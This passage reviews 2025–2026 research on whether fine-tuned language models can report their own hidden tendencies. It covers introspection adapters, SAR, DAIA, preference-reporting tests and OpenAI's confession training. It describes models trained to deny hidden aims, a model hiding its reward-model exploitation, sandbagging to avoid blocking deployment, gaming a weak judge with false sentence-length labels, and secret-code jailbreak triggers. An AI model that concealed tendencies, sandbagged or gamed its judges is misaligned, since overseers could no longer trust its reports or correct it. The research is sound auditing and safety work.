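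The untrained model had no restriction to report. It named at least one of the five ingredients in 65% of its answers to the last question, presumably because the question asked for common ingredients and these five are common. The fall from 0.48, which Agarwal describes as a loss of reporting ability, therefore shows that training removed lucky guesses. The scale of 0 to 5 is also misleading because few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients, so even a perfect report would usually score below 5.

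A model can answer "What would you use?" correctly by listing ingredients and leaving out the five it avoids, as it would in a recipe. To answer "What do you avoid?", it has to describe that behaviour. Agarwal also compared a model's list of what it would use with its actual recipes. The list correctly predicted whether each of the five ingredients would appear 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best probe of the model's internal activity and 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to its restriction and fails only when asked to list the avoided ingredients.

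These figures can't support that conclusion, because the model in this test used garlic in 81% of dishes, so it can't be one of the models that left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. Its list could also have been accurate because it knew the dishes. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce, whatever the model has learned to avoid. The trained models' recipes are better evidence, since 93.7% and 96% of them contained none of the five ingredients, much like the models' lists, although suppressing the words would produce this agreement too.

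Agarwal supplemented the 900 training recipes with 20 questions and answers that named all five ingredients, but the number the model named stayed at 0.16. Agarwal also tried rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out when speaking for itself and including them when speaking for a chef. One reward encouraged the same words that the other discouraged, and the model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere.

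Other research has found the same dependence on wording. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes self-knowledge in earlier studies as "consistently brittle and format-sensitive".

### Preferences that come before the reports

To rule out lucky guesses, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, made the tendency random. They trained models from the Qwen3 family to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might be choosing between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character has a hidden weight p_i between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and prefers the option x with the higher value of:

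$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Suppose two machines differ only in noise, which has a weight of −100, and price, which has a weight of 40. A machine at the top of both ranges scores −60 and one at the bottom of both scores 0, so the character prefers the quieter, cheaper one. The training examples contain only the options and the correct choice. Later, in a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model to state the five weights as numbers, and they compare its answers with the weights they infer from its choices.

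Models of all sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Before training, all but the smallest had also reported their weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training replaced common sense with random weights, and the reports stopped matching. Only the largest model's reports began to recover. After some tuning of the training settings, the recovery was much stronger:

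| Training checkpoint | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns are correlations. The model had learned most of the preferences long before it could report them, and nobody had trained it to report them. A developer who questioned it at the earlier checkpoint would have received confident answers, but the numbers would have had little connection to the model's choices.

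Model size only partly explains how accurately the models report. The 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. In the largest model, the preferences appeared to move five or six layers earlier between the two checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In a single run where the largest model could reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also reported such weights accurately.

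A report can match a choice without having the same cause, so the researchers looked for a shared cause. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on the model from checkpoint 3,000 and another on the model from checkpoint 1,000. The model reported accurately with the first adapter but not with the second. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. The average cosine similarity between these two sets of estimates was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

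They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depended on some of the same weights. But all the accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint, so part of the difference may come from its longer training. The similarity scores also overlapped too much to show whether any one model's report could be trusted.

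### One adapter for hundreds of models

If fine-tuned models often contain information about their tendencies that they don't report, training might bring it out. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed a method with five steps:

1. Start from one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune hundreds of separate copies, each with a known tendency. One brings tidal pools into any conversation, one introduces errors when someone asks it to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks.
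2. Write a first-person description of each tendency.
3. Train a single extra adapter that works on all the copies. Whichever copy it is attached to, it should make that copy describe its own tendency.
4. Collect the adapter's reports on copies that it did not train on, score them for accuracy, and train it further to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the model about itself.

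In the third step, training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

M is the original model, Δ_i the weights that give copy i its tendency, A the shared adapter, x a question and y the correct description. The questions are general and A is the same for every copy, so only Δ_i can indicate which description is correct. To produce correct descriptions, the adapter has to make the answer depend on those weights.

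The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden tendencies, such as promoting Russia's interests. The developers had trained the models not to admit these tendencies when questioned. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its tendency. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter and in 53% with the next-best tool. This is an easy standard because the investigator gets ten guesses, although the models' training to deny their tendencies makes it harder to meet.

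Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to a model that another team had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, the model admitted 16 of its 52 learned behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But it never stated their common aim, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The adapter detected some tendencies unlike any in its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests if the user wrote them in a secret code. A program condensed each model's answers into five guesses, and one of these was right 57.8% of the time. The reports described the willingness to help with harmful requests but didn't mention the code. Shenoy and colleagues do not find the omission surprising, because the names of the codes had appeared only in the users' messages during fine-tuning, not in the models' answers.

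In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on new tendencies of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

### Reports of tendencies that are not there

Introspection adapters also produce many false reports. A model with no tendency like those in the adapter's training set often claims to have one of them. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially in the original model, before any fine-tuning. A likely cause is that every model in the training set had something to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

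False reports also weaken some of the positive results. Two models had learned to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The difference is a useful signal across many answers, but a single claim is weak evidence of sandbagging.

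Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model instead. Their method, SAR, needs the data that developers used to fine-tune the model. It compares the model's average activity on those data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treats the difference v as the direction of the learned behaviour. Training then keeps that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The penalty at each chosen layer is:

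$$\max\left(0,\; \eta - \cos(h, v)\right)$$

Here h is the model's activity and η is a target, normally 0.2. If the cosine is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15, and it falls to zero once the cosine reaches 0.2. Used alone, this penalty can make a model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French. Another penalty therefore keeps the activity close to that of plain English description.

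Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the two methods on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right.

| | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one right answer | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that claimed a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

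The hit rate overstates how reliable a single answer from either method is. If each answer had a 20% chance of being right, 67% of questions would still score a hit. The fall in false claims is also less certain than it appears in the table. When independent raters relabelled the answers, the introspection adapter's false-claim rate was 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's, so the true reduction may be less than half.

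The introspection adapter's scores ranged from 100% on a model that inserts French phrases to 0% on one that switches to French entirely. It also scored 100% on one other model, but its training may have included both of the models on which it scored 100%. SAR scored above 10% on every model, but an auditor can use it only with access to the training data.

An auditor who has the training data can read them directly, so a model's report is most useful if it describes what the model learned from the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to switch to French after a hidden trigger and tested its reports at five stages of training. The model reported the switch correctly on at most 8% of questions when it had barely learned it, and on more than half once it had mostly learned it. The training data were the same throughout, which is good evidence that the reports depend on the model's state.

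### Changes that nobody intended

In all these tests, someone had deliberately trained the tendency into the model. Developers more often worry about side effects of training, such as a model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests after being trained on customer-support conversations. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They measured how readily each model complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared the results with those of the original model before fine-tuning.

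They then trained adapters to make each model report whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same in a given category. In a standard introspection adapter, the extra weights process only the input to each layer. The researchers' version, DAIA, also processes the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models not used to train the adapters, in familiar and new categories.

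| Method | Qwen3, familiar | Qwen3, new | Gemma 3, familiar | Gemma 3, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than if they had always given the most common answer. With one, they often did only slightly better than that, and for Gemma 3 in new categories even DAIA gained less than a percentage point. The probes also did better than both adapters when the models were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone doesn't show a clear practical advantage for adapters. However, a model with an adapter can also describe the change in free text, which a probe can't do, and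 these descriptions were much better than those from models without adapters.

The contrast with AuditBench may partly reflect the size of the tendency. A deliberately trained tendency is usually the main change from fine-tuning, while a side effect can be a small part of a larger change.

### Training a model to admit what it knows

A model with access to its strategy may still give a false answer about it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied this by writing a hidden aim into the model's instructions. In one task, the model booked flights for visitors and was told to choose only American Airlines, even at a much higher price, and to keep this secret. The model could read its aim at any time, so the experiment tests its willingness to report the aim, not its access to anything it had learned.

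The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer had been correct. None of the exchanges involved a hidden aim. Before this training, the model never admitted to having one. Afterwards, its answers distinguished cases with and without a hidden aim almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of the hidden aim, depending on the task.

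The wording of the questions again affected how much the model disclosed. It disclosed most when the questioning began with a multiple-choice question and became more open. Starting with an open question led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well than questions about hidden aims.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies a related idea to a model's everyday mistakes and shortcuts. The model first answers the user and is then asked for a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the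 admission.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed therefore depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

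One experiment deliberately used the same weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted this. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

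In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an honest confession can earn more reward than a false denial. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy, because the confession points to the fault and the judge only has to check it.

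The argument is weaker when the judge can't find the fault on its own. If the model says its answer is fine, the judge has to recheck the whole answer to catch the lie. A model that learned which faults the judge tends to miss could get more reward by denying those and confessing the rest. OpenAI did not observe this, and attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an unnoticed mistake. But this confusion is also a failure of access, since the model can't confess a shortcut it doesn't recognize as one.

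Confessions also cover only part of a strategy, because they state which instructions the model broke but may leave out why. On a test of sandbagging, confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the cases Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly state that it was avoiding a score that would have prevented its deployment. They also gave a monitor either the model's confession or its chain of thought and tested whether it could tell if a hint or bias had influenced the answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

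### The agent's own report, or a reading of the agent

An introspection adapter's output depends on the weights that cause the tendency. That alone doesn't make it the model's own report, because a probe's output also depends on those weights and nobody would call it the model's report. Unlike a probe, an adapter adds weights to the model, and the model itself then produces the words. Whether those words are the model's report depends on how much the added weights contribute to them.

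Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapters do little. In Qwen3-14B, they replaced the adapter with one fixed direction in a single layer, and the rate of correct reports still rose to 2.38 times its level without any adapter. This direction is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain information about which tendency a particular model has. That information must come from the model, and the direction apparently just prompts the model to state it. Yoshida and colleagues found something similar when they swapped internal activity between models that had become safer and models that had become riskier. The models' answers depended more on the output of the original weights in late layers than on the adapters' output.

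SAR is closer to a measuring instrument, because its training adds the direction for the learned behaviour to the model's activations while the model answers. As with concept injection, the model may then name the behaviour without having recognized it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) explicitly separates the agent from the reporter. Its adapter stays off while the model works, then switches on to write a review of the answer. The review never reaches the user or the original model. Kutsyk and Zieliński report a 96% success rate in one test on a model with a hidden aim. The reviewer shares most of its weights with the agent, but it is a different system with different training, so its honesty does not show that the agent would give the same account if asked directly.

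A confession comes from the same weights that produced the answer, and the model can draw on the internal activity from its original work. But it can also read the answer. Anyone who counts the words in the letter can see that the sentences are the wrong length, so the model could confess to this accurately without access to its strategy. To help separate these possibilities, Barak and colleagues propose testing whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but they had not yet run this comparison.

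For an auditor, a reading can be as useful as a report if its error rate is known for the kind of model being examined. The distinction matters more to someone who relies on what a model says in ordinary use, when no adapter is attached. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense of privileged access. Researchers could investigate this by applying the test from the preference study to an introspection adapter, checking whether the weights that matter most for a tendency also matter most for reporting it.
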